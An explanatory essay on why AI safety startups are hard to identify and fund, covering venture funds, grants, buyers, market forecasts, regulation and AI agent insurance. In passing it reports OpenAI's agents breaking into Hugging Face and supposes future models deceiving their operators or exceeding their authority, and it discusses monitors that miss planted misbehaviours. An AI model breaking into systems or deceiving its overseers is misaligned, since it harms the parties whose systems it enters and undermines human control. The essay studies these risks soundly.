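# Why AI safety startups are hard to identify and support

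## What an AI safety startup is and how venture capital works

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Researchers in AI laboratories, universities and charities do much of this work. Some people think companies should do more of it, and a few investment funds exist to back companies working on AI safety.

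Money for AI in general is abundant. Venture investors, who buy shares in young companies, put $698 billion into startups worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, and AI companies took 82.7% of the value of American deals (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). Yet people who want to pay for safety work often say there are too few organisations to fund. EA Funds, a grantmaking programme tied to the effective altruism movement, announced a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 on the premise that organisations are scarce and good founders hard to find. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, writes in *AI safety needs startups* that there are plenty of researchers and advocates but "not enough builders" to turn their insights into products.

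Neither of these is a venture fund, and EA Funds had nonprofits and individuals in mind at least as much as companies. Ralston, who does manage a fund, takes the opposite view in *How profits can drive AI safety*, that "plenty of startups" are already trying. Nobody in this exchange gives a number, and much of the disagreement is over what each person would call a safety startup.

### Three kinds of company under one label

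In the strict sense, an AI safety startup is a young for-profit company whose founders intend its product or research to reduce serious harm from AI. People also commonly use the term for companies with quite different aims.

Some companies set out to prevent catastrophe. Apollo Research, which tests the most capable AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes its mission as understanding and addressing extreme risks from those models. It began as a nonprofit project and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026), a for-profit company whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Yet its first product is a practical tool for today's customers that monitors AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

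A much larger set of companies secures or tests the AI products that businesses use now. This work is usually called AI assurance, which covers products and services that test, monitor, secure, audit or insure AI systems. Hush Security, for example, sells software that controls what a company's AI agents and other automated accounts may do. It raised $30 million in July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Venture Capital & Startup Funding Roundup, July 28, 2026* (2026). The roundup also cites a count by the data firm Crunchbase, which found that startups combining AI and security had raised $855 million in more than 150 first rounds that year. Customers don't need to care whether a founder worries about catastrophe or simply sells security, and the field includes both kinds.

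Other AI companies call themselves responsible. They build and sell AI, and they say they do it safely. Anthropic is the obvious example. In a reply to sceptics under the LessWrong copy of BlueDot's essay *AI safety needs startups*, one of its writers described Anthropic as a company that started explicitly with safety and now clearly accelerates frontier AI development.

The term is loose enough for investors to define it almost however they like. Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, said he would fund companies whose main objective is safe AI, which he had "(very broadly)" defined. According to TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*, his definition included AI tools for forecasting and business negotiation. Commercial lists can be even looser. In *AI Safety*, New Market Pitch, a seller of market reports, puts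 Braintrust first in one category. Braintrust's software helps companies notice when a change has made their AI application worse.

A definition that wide should include many companies. But Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve existential threats from misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend. Any shortage is therefore probably of companies trying to prevent catastrophe. These companies are also hard to distinguish from the rest, because the definition depends on what founders intend, and a tool for monitoring agents may look much the same whoever sells it.

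### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a pool of investors' money, usually run for about ten years, that buys shares in young companies. The money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, endowments, foundations or rich individuals, who commit a sum at the start. The fund's managers choose the investments and call in the money as they find companies to invest in.

One example of a venture fund is 224 Ventures, which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Oriol Vinyals have joined. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund has more than $100 million in assets, writes cheques of $1 million to $5 million to early-stage AI companies, and draws its limited partners mostly from the AI industry. Leaving aside fees and reserves for later rounds, $100 million covers between 20 and 100 such cheques.

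Most companies in a typical venture fund fail or return less than the fund invested in them. Managers invest anyway because the fund can lose only what it paid for a company's shares, while its possible gain is unlimited. AE Studio's *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) points out that most venture returns come from a small percentage of investments. Those few successes must cover all the fund's losses and fees before its limited partners make a profit. A company likely to earn a steady few million dollars a year may be a good business, but it is a poor venture investment because even complete success would barely change the fund's total return. A safety company with a dozen possible customers can easily be in this position, however useful its work is.

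Managers also have to think about their next fund, which they usually start raising a few years into the current one, long before most of their companies have produced any cash. Prospective limited partners therefore look at the record so far. Peter Walker of Carta, which makes software for tracking who owns shares in startups, told Fortune (2025) that funds which started in 2020, invested at the high prices of 2021 and had produced no cash by 2025 would struggle to raise again in 2026 and 2027. A young fund's record consists largely of the prices that later investors pay for shares in its companies, so its managers have a reason to prefer companies that can soon raise more money at a higher price.

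Two kinds of venture fund invest in AI safety. A dedicated fund, such as Ralston's Safe AI Fund, has the stated purpose of investing in AI safety, security or assurance. An adjacent fund has AI safety as one of several interests. When good AI safety startups are scarce, an adjacent fund can invest in other startups, but a dedicated fund has told its limited partners that it won't.

### From a SAFE to an exit

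Founders and investors often cannot agree on what an early-stage company is worth. A SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", lets them postpone that decision because the investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. The contract usually sets a cap, the highest company value at which the money will convert into shares.

TechCrunch reported that Ralston planned to write cheques of $100,000 with a $10 million valuation cap. Under the standard SAFE now in use, those terms buy 1% of the company, measured just before the next round's money arrives. Suppose the next investors value the company at $40 million before putting in $10 million. The early investor's 1% becomes 0.8% of a company worth $50 million, or $400,000 on paper. If the company never raises another round, the SAFE may never turn into shares.

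The seed round is a company's first sizeable outside investment, and it often consists of SAFEs. It pays for building a product and finding the first customers. A Series A normally follows once the company can show some demand. In a Series A, investors negotiate a price, buy shares outright and often take a seat on the board. Later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on.

The names of funding rounds indicate their order but are a poor guide to their size. Hush Security's Series A was $30 million. TypeSafe AI, which makes AI models for automating decisions inside software, raised $870 million in its Series A, according to *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026). At a valuation of $7.5 billion, its investors received roughly a tenth of the company. Sequent, a London startup whose tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules, raised only $2.2 million in November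 2026. Part of that came from Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Dina's *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026).

An exit is the sale or stock market listing of a company, which lets investors turn their shares into money. Until then, most of their gains exist only on paper. When a large AI company buys a safety startup for a good price, the investors have their exit regardless of what happens to the product afterward.

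### Grants and equity

The other main source of money for safety work is philanthropy, usually through grants. A grantmaker expects work in return, such as research, a working prototype or trained people, but does not get the money back. An equity investor buys part of the company and expects to sell it later for much more.

Grantmakers and venture investors both accept frequent failure. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to justify the rest, and venture investors reason similarly. But a grantmaker can count a project as a success if it makes the world safer, even if nobody pays for it, while a venture fund manager needs financial returns to repay limited partners.

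Far more venture capital goes into AI than grant money goes into AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's grantmakers, estimates that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Its figures for all funders in 2025 add up to roughly $550 million, with some double counting. BlueDot Impact puts venture investment in AI in 2025 at about $190 billion. This comparison makes the case for startups look stronger than it is, because most of that venture money was meant for fast-growing AI businesses and was never available to a company with a narrow safety product.

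Advocates of startups also say that grants are slow, which was never true of every grantmaker and is less true now. *Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026), for example, contrasts annual funding cycles with the quick feedback a business gets from customers. But Manifund, an online platform for public grants, can complete a grant in days. Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026, plans four rounds a year and allowed two months between its first deadline and its recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, is slower. Its 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November. A willing investor can sign a SAFE within days, but finding one may take a founder months. AE Studio describes people in this field who raised too little, too late, and then spent time they needed for the work on fundraising.

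Grants suit work that has no customer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That investigation probably would not have attracted investors. Equity lets an organisation hire well ahead of its revenue, pay staff partly in shares and change its product without asking a donor. BlueDot Impact adds that a company with a good business case can replace an investor who loses interest, while a nonprofit depends on a handful of grantmakers. One reason Apollo Research gave for changing from a nonprofit to a company was that it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. In return for their money, equity investors get a claim on the company's growth and may press for it.

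Some funders, such as the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, both make grants and invest for profit. Mike McCormick, who founded Halcyon Futures, has combined grants, investments and help for new projects since 2022, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. If the AI boom ended, philanthropic funding might fall along with venture capital. Manifund's founder, Chen (2026), suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that much of the wealth of major donors, including Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's main backer Dustin Moskovitz, depends on AI.

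### From forum posts to funds, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, detailed proposals appeared on AI safety forums for companies that would do alignment work for profit. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Late that year, Eric Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* described eleven business ideas, including software for testing language models and a service that attacks them to find weaknesses. Ho, who had co-founded a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, argued that venture capital would let safety organisations grow beyond what donors could support. In the comments, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned that the pressures on a company to pursue profit are much more tangible than the pressures to pursue safety.

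AE Studio, a software consultancy with its own alignment research, published its call for more AI safety startups in 2024 and announced a competition with $50,000 in seed funding. Incubators also support new AI safety organisations. Catalyze Impact, for example, helps people find co-founders, test ideas and raise their first money. Ralston's fund followed in 2025, though he declined to disclose its size or backers, according to Maginative's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. In November 2025, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field drives founders away by giving them too little status compared with researchers.

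In January 2026 Apollo Research, whose chief executive had written the warning about profit, became a for-profit company. BlueDot Impact was by then building its own incubator, and it reported in an essay that year that at least four startups had come out of its AI strategy course. Later in 2026 EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging a little over $40,000 each. It also opened the Transformative AI Fund, starting with about $1 million.

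## Who pays for AI safety, and for which kinds

Companies readily pay to prevent their own losses but have much less reason to pay to prevent other people's, and the harm from a catastrophe caused by AI would fall mostly on other people. Economists call such harm an externality: an effect on people outside a transaction, which the price therefore doesn't reflect. Externalities explain much of why some AI safety products sell well while others, which may matter more, hardly sell at all.

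### Why a firm turns down a useful product

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to deal with customers and suppliers. The agent's mistakes cost the firm $2 million in an average year and cost other people $50 million. A startup offers a $1.5 million monitoring product that would halve both losses. The firm would save only $1 million, so it declines, even though total harm would fall by $26 million.

A better product wouldn't necessarily help. Even if the startup's product prevented all the harm to other people, it would still save the firm only $1 million. The startup could cut its price below that, if it could afford to. Otherwise, the firm needs a financial reason to prevent the other $50 million in harm.

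Liability is one possible reason for the firm to buy the product. If the firm had to compensate everyone its agent harmed, the product would save it $26 million a year. Much weaker liability would also be enough. The firm is $500,000 short of breaking even on the product, which prevents $25 million of harm to others, so it should buy if it expects to pay for more than 2% of that harm.

Liability works only if the firm can pay. Suppose the $50 million is the average from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $50 billion disaster, and the firm has $100 million in assets. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $100,000 a year. Halving the risk saves it $50,000. Together with the $1 million from before, the product is worth $1.05 million to the firm, which again declines to buy it even though it is fully liable. Liability is therefore a poor way to create demand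 for preventing catastrophes, unless the companies responsible are very rich.

The discount an insurer could offer a firm for using a safety product depends on the firm's liability. If the firm owes nothing to outsiders, it needs cover only for its own $2 million of losses, and the discount could be about $1 million at most. If the firm is fully liable and can pay, the discount could approach $26 million. But the insurer has to be able to tell that the product works, or it will charge careful and careless firms the same.

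If the law requires a firm to use the product, which costs $500,000 a year, a firm that cares only about money will comply when the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is larger than that cost. A $10 million fine with a 10% chance of detection would be enough, because the expected fine is $1 million. However, if the law just requires "monitoring", a rival startup may sell a $100,000 product that passes inspection without preventing any harm.

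### The possible buyers

The obvious customers for work on catastrophic risk are the AI labs that build the most capable models. In 2023 Eric Ho thought they mainly wanted evaluations, data labelling and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He expected a small market in which each customer might pay a lot. Gryphon Scientific, for example, worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) reports that the consultancy Deloitte then bought Gryphon.

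These purchases bear on catastrophic risk more directly than almost any others. But only a handful of labs build the most advanced models, and a company that loses one of five possible customers is in trouble. Labs can also do the work themselves. Ho warned that anyone selling evaluations would compete with nonprofits that offered them for free.

Businesses that deploy AI are a far larger group of potential buyers. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that organisations will spend $2.8 billion on software for securing AI in 2026. That includes $508 million to protect AI applications from attack and $433 million to control how people use AI tools. It also includes $275 million for governance platforms, which help companies keep track of their AI systems and follow the rules, and $251 million for gateways, which sit between a company's software and the models it uses. Gartner puts nearly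 half the total under "other".

Most of this spending protects the buyer from leaks, attacks and expensive mistakes. Some of the same tools might help contain a dangerous AI system, but few customers buy them for that reason. In a comment on Ho's post, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described the temptation this creates. A company starts out wanting to evaluate the most advanced models, because they are the most likely to be risky. It then finds that few organisations build them, while many others would pay well for tests of their ordinary applications.

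Governments are unusual customers because protecting third parties is part of their job. In the example, a government could pay the $1.5 million itself and spare its citizens $25 million of harm. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, by Apart, a research organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, lists some of the things governments might want. Regulators need ways to audit companies and to keep track of openly available models. States may also want assurance that other states aren't misusing AI, perhaps through a treaty that lets them monitor computing power. These products could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, but few governments have the expertise to judge them, and there is currently no such treaty to create demand for monitoring.

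Governments can also create demand before there is an ordinary market, as they sometimes do for defences against biological attack. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed that the British government spend an initial £50 million on "pull mechanisms", which pay a company only after it has solved a specified problem. They suggested, for example, a £10 million prize for methods that let an outside auditor verify facts about an AI model without seeing its private data. A prize like this gives founders a reason to work on something no business would buy yet, but officials have to know in advance which problem they want solved.

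Insurers may pay for testing, or require their clients to, because they need to know which AI systems are likely to lead to claims. There are many insurers, and some have begun writing policies specifically for AI agents. Insurers mostly care about harms large enough to produce claims and small enough to insure.

Safety nonprofits are the buyers most likely to care about preventing catastrophe for its own sake. They need tools for studying models and running experiments. But at most a few dozen could afford a substantial product, their grants are unpredictable, and purchases may need approval from boards or donors. A large increase in philanthropic money could make nonprofits and foundations much bigger customers.

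### Can a startup live on these customers?

Pessimists think these markets are a bad place to start a company. Founders usually expect their first idea to fail, so Y Combinator recommends a "fertile idea space", a large, active field where they can find another problem nearby. AI safety looks infertile by this standard. If six labs and ten nonprofits don't want a tool for inspecting the inside of a model, its maker may struggle to find a second product those customers want. Specialised tools are also expensive to build, so the company may not have money left for a second attempt.

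Founders also struggle to find out whether anyone will want a product for a problem that hasn't happened yet. They normally test an idea by talking to potential customers. A bank can tell a founder how much it lost to fraud last year and what it would pay to lose less, but it can't say with any confidence what it would pay to stop a future AI system from deceiving its operators. These conversations may therefore not show whether the founder is right about the danger.

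The pessimists' argument applies best to companies that sell to researchers, and it was stronger a few years ago. In 2023, Ho suggested products for testing and restricting AI agents but called the ideas a bit early, because hardly any agents were economically useful. Businesses now use agents widely enough that companies that build controls for them can raise tens of millions of dollars. Some future problems do become current ones, but a startup working on one has to survive until it does.

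Advocates of safety startups also argue that revenue is valuable feedback. A company soon learns if nobody wants its product, while researchers can spend years on the wrong problem if they keep persuading grantmakers. Revenue can show that a product solves the customer's problem, so this feedback is useful when the customer is the person at risk. But revenue doesn't measure harm to anyone else. In the worked example, poor sales would lead the startup to abandon a product that prevents $26 million of harm for $1.5 million.

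The advocates also argue that safety checks can be put in many places besides the labs. They compare a request to an AI system with a card payment, which passes through a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, any of which can catch fraud. Similarly, a request to an AI application may pass through filters, software that chooses a model, monitoring tools and the model's own safeguards. That gives startups several layers to work on and many more customers.

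I think this is the best reply to the claim that there are too few buyers, at least for misuse and everyday failures.

Businesses have a weaker commercial incentive to pay for protection against catastrophic risk. Rules about who must refund a fraudulent payment give banks and shops a reason to pay for fraud detection, but no comparable rule makes the company at each layer of an AI system pay for a disaster. Checking one business's AI traffic also does nothing about models that people run elsewhere without such checks.

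### The comparison with cybersecurity

Ralston compares AI safety with cybersecurity, which he calls a $300 billion industry. He argues that security made the internet economy possible, because companies could build on the internet only once people trusted it. AI safety could do the same for AI, and investors could profit from it without needing to be altruistic.

The comparison works well for products that protect the customer. A company buys cybersecurity because an attack could shut down its operations or expose its data, and it will buy protection for its AI agents for the same reasons. Some of these purchases also help outsiders. A lab that keeps thieves from taking its most capable model protects both its own business and everyone the thieves might have harmed.

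But cybersecurity customers mostly protect themselves, so the comparison fails when the buyer and the victim are different people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could buy better defences for itself but not better-behaved agents for OpenAI. Ralston's other example, air travel, has a similar limitation. Passengers risk their own lives and can refuse to fly, whereas most people affected by an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it.

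### How big the market is

Ho guessed in 2023 that risk and compliance would grow to take a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all AI spending over the following decade. According to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*, the research firm Dell'Oro Group forecasts almost $8 billion of spending on AI systems security in 2030, when businesses could be spending $400 billion on AI. That is about 2%, whereas Ho's range, taken as 5% to 9%, would mean $20 billion to $36 billion.

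Ho's figure includes compliance, while Dell'Oro's covers only security. Companies also do a lot of this work themselves. A commenter on Apart's essay pointed out that ordinary AI budgets already include reliability, security, monitoring and alignment work. So Ho could be right about the total even if startups receive only a small part of it.

Juniper Ventures made a much larger forecast. It invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, which has invested in one of its funds. Juniper's *AI Assurance Tech Report* projected growth from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, according to Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways. At a constant growth rate, the 2026 figure would be about $14.5 billion, about five times Gartner's estimate for that year.

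Juniper used a broader definition, which includes alignment techniques, secure hardware and tools for identifying AI-generated content, but the gap is hard to explain by definitions alone. Gartner expects spending to reach $7.7 billion in 2028. If spending kept growing at the 2028 rate, it would be about $20 billion in 2030. Juniper's forecast is almost fourteen times that, and Juniper had an interest in the market looking large.

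However, market estimates can vary widely with the definition used. Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* gives the British government's count of about 524 AI assurance firms, with combined revenue of more than £1 billion. That is a large share of Gartner's worldwide figure for a single country. The government's definition includes work on fairness, transparency and privacy, and its projection of £6.5 billion by 2035 is much lower than Juniper's.

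Crunchbase's count of seed rounds in AI and security put 2026 on course for a record, ChinaTechNews reported in July. The average round was under $6 million. But these figures reflect what investors expect customers to buy, and they include companies that use AI for ordinary security. In cybersecurity as a whole, the number of seed deals fell slightly in the second quarter, according to figures from the investor DataTribe cited in Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026).

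New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* used a narrower count and found only nine disclosed rounds, worth $439 million, for companies focused on AI safety in the first five months of 2026. Three companies raised 81.5% of the money: LMArena, which compares AI models; Goodfire, which studies their inner workings; and WitnessAI, which monitors how businesses use them. The analysis found no qualifying round for a company selling only guardrails, the filters that block unwanted inputs and outputs. Larger products increasingly include guardrails.

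Competition from established vendors is a problem for startups even when demand is growing. A customer may prefer adding a feature from an existing supplier to signing a contract with a new company. Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, and larger security companies to buy many of the startups in other areas.

### Demand that the law creates

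Regulation can make companies pay for safety they would not otherwise buy. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare mandatory AI standards with emissions standards, which led to large investments in climate technology. They point to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of risky advanced models to evaluate them, reduce risks, document serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Each duty could bring customers to startups.

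Three American states have also passed laws covering frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

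A lab can meet many of these requirements with its own lawyers and safety staff, though it may choose to buy software for tracking incidents or hire someone to test its safeguards. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways doubt that reporting rules do much for innovation. They argue that climate laws requiring companies only to report their emissions would not have produced the clean technology that was needed.

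Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Labs can't do these audits themselves, so the law should create paying customers for outside firms. It also gives those firms more than a year to prepare.

The market may still be small. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, auditors would share $50 million. That could support several good businesses, but probably not many that would interest a venture fund. Large accounting and consulting firms will also want the work, and Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon Scientific shows that they can buy the expertise they lack. A startup founded in late 2026 would need other income until the audits begin.

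How much the audits reduce catastrophic risk will depend on whether auditors have to test if a lab's model is dangerous or only check that the lab followed its written procedures. Ho thought separate companies might end up doing these two jobs, and that compliance auditing would be the better business because testing for dangerous capabilities would need a lot of manual work. If so, the law could create a profitable industry that mostly checks documents, while the more useful testing is still short of money.

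### Insurance for AI agents

Insurance could create demand for AI safety before detailed regulation exists, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the clearest attempt at this. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*) and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Ralston's fund is one of its investors. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

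AIUC starts with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Independent auditors then test an agent against it, trying to make the agent invent facts, leak data or take dangerous actions. Insurers cover some of the losses the agent might cause, at a price that reflects how well it did in the tests. Kvist compares this with car insurance, where a driver may pay less for a car with airbags. AIUC is trying to give insurers the information they need to offer the discount in the worked example.

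AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), shows what an audit might involve. Suppose an AI agent could issue a refund without permission. The company using it can restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the size of its transactions, record all its actions and require a person to approve sensitive ones. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The company fixes what the tester finds, tests again and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

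ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became an early customer of AIUC. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs' policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Traditional insurers back the policy. The appeal was partly commercial, as ElevenLabs' co-founder said certification would help companies deploy its agents at scale with confidence, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Insurance can therefore make each agent safer while leading businesses to use more agents.

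Many businesses have not needed separate cover for AI agents because their existing policies might already pay. An AIUC report estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies that neither mention nor exclude them (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). But since January 2026, a standard industry form has let American insurers exclude some generative AI harms from general liability policies. In November, as those exclusions spread, the insurer Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

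Kvist predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. That is more than Dell'Oro expects businesses to spend on AI altogether, so the prediction is very unlikely to come true. Buyers also have to trust AIUC's certificate. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that its weight will depend on how AIUC runs the standard and whether the market accepts it. A company that writes a standard and earns money when others adopt it has a reason to keep it achievable.

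Catastrophes are harder to insure. Insurers can cover thousands of houses against fire because the houses rarely all burn at once, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one flaw could cause losses at all of them. AIUC recognises this danger and asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage financial institutions to track the models and suppliers they have in common. An insurer with many clients using the same model would have a reason to care about that model's safety. But insurers also limit how much each policy pays, so most of the losses from a $50 billion disaster would still fall on people who had no part in buying the insurance.

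## How to tell whether a company makes AI safer

Suppose a company sells software that stops AI customer-service agents from promising refunds the business never offered. The software works, and ten thousand businesses buy it. It doesn't change the chance that a far more capable model inside an AI lab will deceive the people running it. It does lead businesses that had kept AI away from their customers to start using it, so the labs earn more and can spend more on the next model. The company has helped its customers, but it may also have brought dangerous AI slightly closer.

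Good sales are weak evidence that a company reduces catastrophic risk. The founder of Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave over long tasks, describes impact as magnitude times direction and thinks most people give more weight to magnitude. Revenue measures magnitude fairly well. Carol, the main writer of a Manifund essay urging founders not to default to nonprofits, calls revenue a useful proxy but doesn't think that making money proves a company is valuable to the world.

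To judge whether a company makes AI safer, an investor has to know which harm its product reduces and whether it will still reduce that harm as models improve. The investor also has to know whether someone else would have built the product anyway, and whether it speeds up progress in AI capabilities.

### Which harm, and for how long

Some products may both protect ordinary customers and reduce extreme risks. In *The case for AGI safety products*, published when Apollo Research became a company, Hobbhahn (2026) argues that companies should build such products. By AGI he means AI that can complete research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer.

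Hobbhahn sees two ways for one product to serve both purposes. First, a method that works for one problem may work for others. A reliable way to read a model's inner workings would help a bank check its lending software and help a lab look for signs of deception. Second, the solution to today's problem may be part of the solution to a later one. Access controls that limit what a dishonest employee can do would also limit a misaligned AI. The refund software has neither advantage, because it compares an agent's promises with a list of company policies, and no lab can list everything a deceptive model might do.

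A product that reduces the right harm today may still stop working on later models. Hobbhahn expects AGI to have the same basic design as current systems, with much more training. If so, a company could adapt its evaluation tools fairly easily. Monitoring would be possible even if a model's reasoning became unreadable, because agents would probably still use English and code to work with other software. Computer security would carry over best, since it depends mostly on what a system can access.

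He says his argument depends on this assumption, and that people who think safety mainly needs theoretical breakthroughs should not accept it. He is also less confident about AI far beyond human ability. Monitoring is his best candidate for a product that sells and lasts, but he wrote that nobody had yet verified this in practice. His own company sells monitoring, and he lists motivated reasoning among the dangers that worry him personally.

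An investor can test part of a startup's claim to make AI safer. If the startup built a monitor for last year's models, it could run that monitor unchanged on this year's models and count how many planted misbehaviours it misses. If the miss rate has risen from 5% to 30%, customers may still renew because the startup will update the monitor. But the safety benefit then depends on constant updates, which is worrying if one missed failure could be catastrophic. A good result would be reassuring about only one year of progress in AI models.

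### Would someone else have built it?

A company's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Venture investors look for strong demand, which also attracts rivals. In a field as crowded as AI security, one more company selling controls for business agents may do well and still add little, because its customers could have bought something similar.

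Hobbhahn replies that many products people would buy are not certain to be built. He thinks the market for AGI safety products would take years to appear by itself. Few people understand the dangers well enough to build products that address them, and a company interested only in profit would tend to wait until customers had already seen failures, which is too late for a danger that has to be prevented the first time.

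In BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups*, Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby make a similar argument from the history of software. Businesses had taken payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made this easy for programmers, only started in 2010. The example shows that a good opportunity can go unused for years, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens, because they chose a company they already knew had succeeded.

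They also point out that arriving six months earlier could matter if AI is advancing quickly. If a rival would have sold the same product a year later, the company's contribution is one year of protection. That year could matter a great deal if labs first deploy a model capable of serious harm during it, but very little if no dangerous models exist yet.

An investor's counterfactual impact is usually smaller than the company's. When a startup has more investment offers than it can accept, a safety-minded fund that gets a place in the round mostly displaces another investor. The fund's money matters more to a company that other investors have turned down, although they may have had good reasons. The company's impact also depends on what its staff would otherwise have done. If it hires three researchers from a nonprofit that tests advanced models, the loss of the tests they would have done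 there reduces its net benefit to safety.

### A worked example

Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, its product does 100 units of good, but there is a 70% chance that another firm would have supplied the same benefit, so the company adds 30 units on average. Success also causes 5 units of harm by speeding up AI, so the company's expected value is 0.1 × (30 − 5) = 2.5 units. If the harm were 40 units instead, the expected value would be −1, meaning the company would do more harm than good on average.

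These units are invented. An investor could estimate the chance of success from the record of similar startups, but nobody measures the other quantities well, and they decide whether the answer is positive or negative. Small changes in what the harm figure means also matter:

| Assumptions | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of harm, only if the company succeeds | 0.1 × (30 − 5) | 2.5 |
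| 40 units of harm, only if it succeeds | 0.1 × (30 − 40) | −1 |
| 40 units of harm, with a 70% chance that the rival would have caused it too | 0.1 × (30 − 12) | 1.8 |
| 5 units of harm, whether or not it succeeds | 0.1 × 30 − 5 | −2 |

In the third case, the investor applies the same discount to the harm as to the benefit. This is reasonable if the rival's product would have been identical. An investor who discounts only one side can make almost any company look good or bad.

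A startup can sell useful tools to labs for two years, then run out of money and close before it has made anything safer. The labs keep what they learned from those tools and may hire the staff. If a startup could fail this way, a low chance of success makes the investment worse for the world as well as for the fund.

### Can a safety product make the race faster?

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Landes and Mawby's essay objected that a lab with a better alignment technique can race harder while keeping its risk the same. On this view, AI's unreliability slows its development and gives the world time to prepare, so a startup that fixes the problem leaves less of that time.

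The essay answers that labs race because of money, appeals to national security and a general preference for building things, and that they don't justify racing by pointing to alignment research. It says fewer obvious mistakes might make it slightly harder to win public support for a pause, but that this probably wouldn't change much.

Their reply deals with how labs justify racing, but a product can speed up AI development even if no one uses it to justify racing. Companies buy more from the labs when AI agents are reliable, and the labs spend some of that money on research. A commenter under Hobbhahn's essay describes the same process as a benefit. The extra cost of making AI safe is known as an "alignment tax", and the commenter thinks this tax is negative for some alignment work, because the work makes AI more valuable and so gives companies a reason to do more of it. The commenter may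 be right about the incentive, but by making AI more valuable, safety work could also speed up its development.

More use can also cancel out a safety improvement. If a product halves the number of accidents per task but leads customers to give AI three times as many tasks, accidents rise by 50%. Customers may gladly accept this because they also get three times as much work done.

Safety products differ a lot in how much they accelerate AI. Better protection against model theft does little to improve the model, but a tool that lets one person supervise a thousand agents may greatly increase how many agents a company uses. The sales pitch can help an investor judge this, because customers who buy a product mainly to use more AI are paying partly for acceleration.

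Defenders of safety startups also reply that the whole economy is already pushing to make AI more capable, so a small company can hardly add to the pressure. That is plausible for most companies but less convincing for one that sells to the few frontier labs.

### Why people disagree about actual companies

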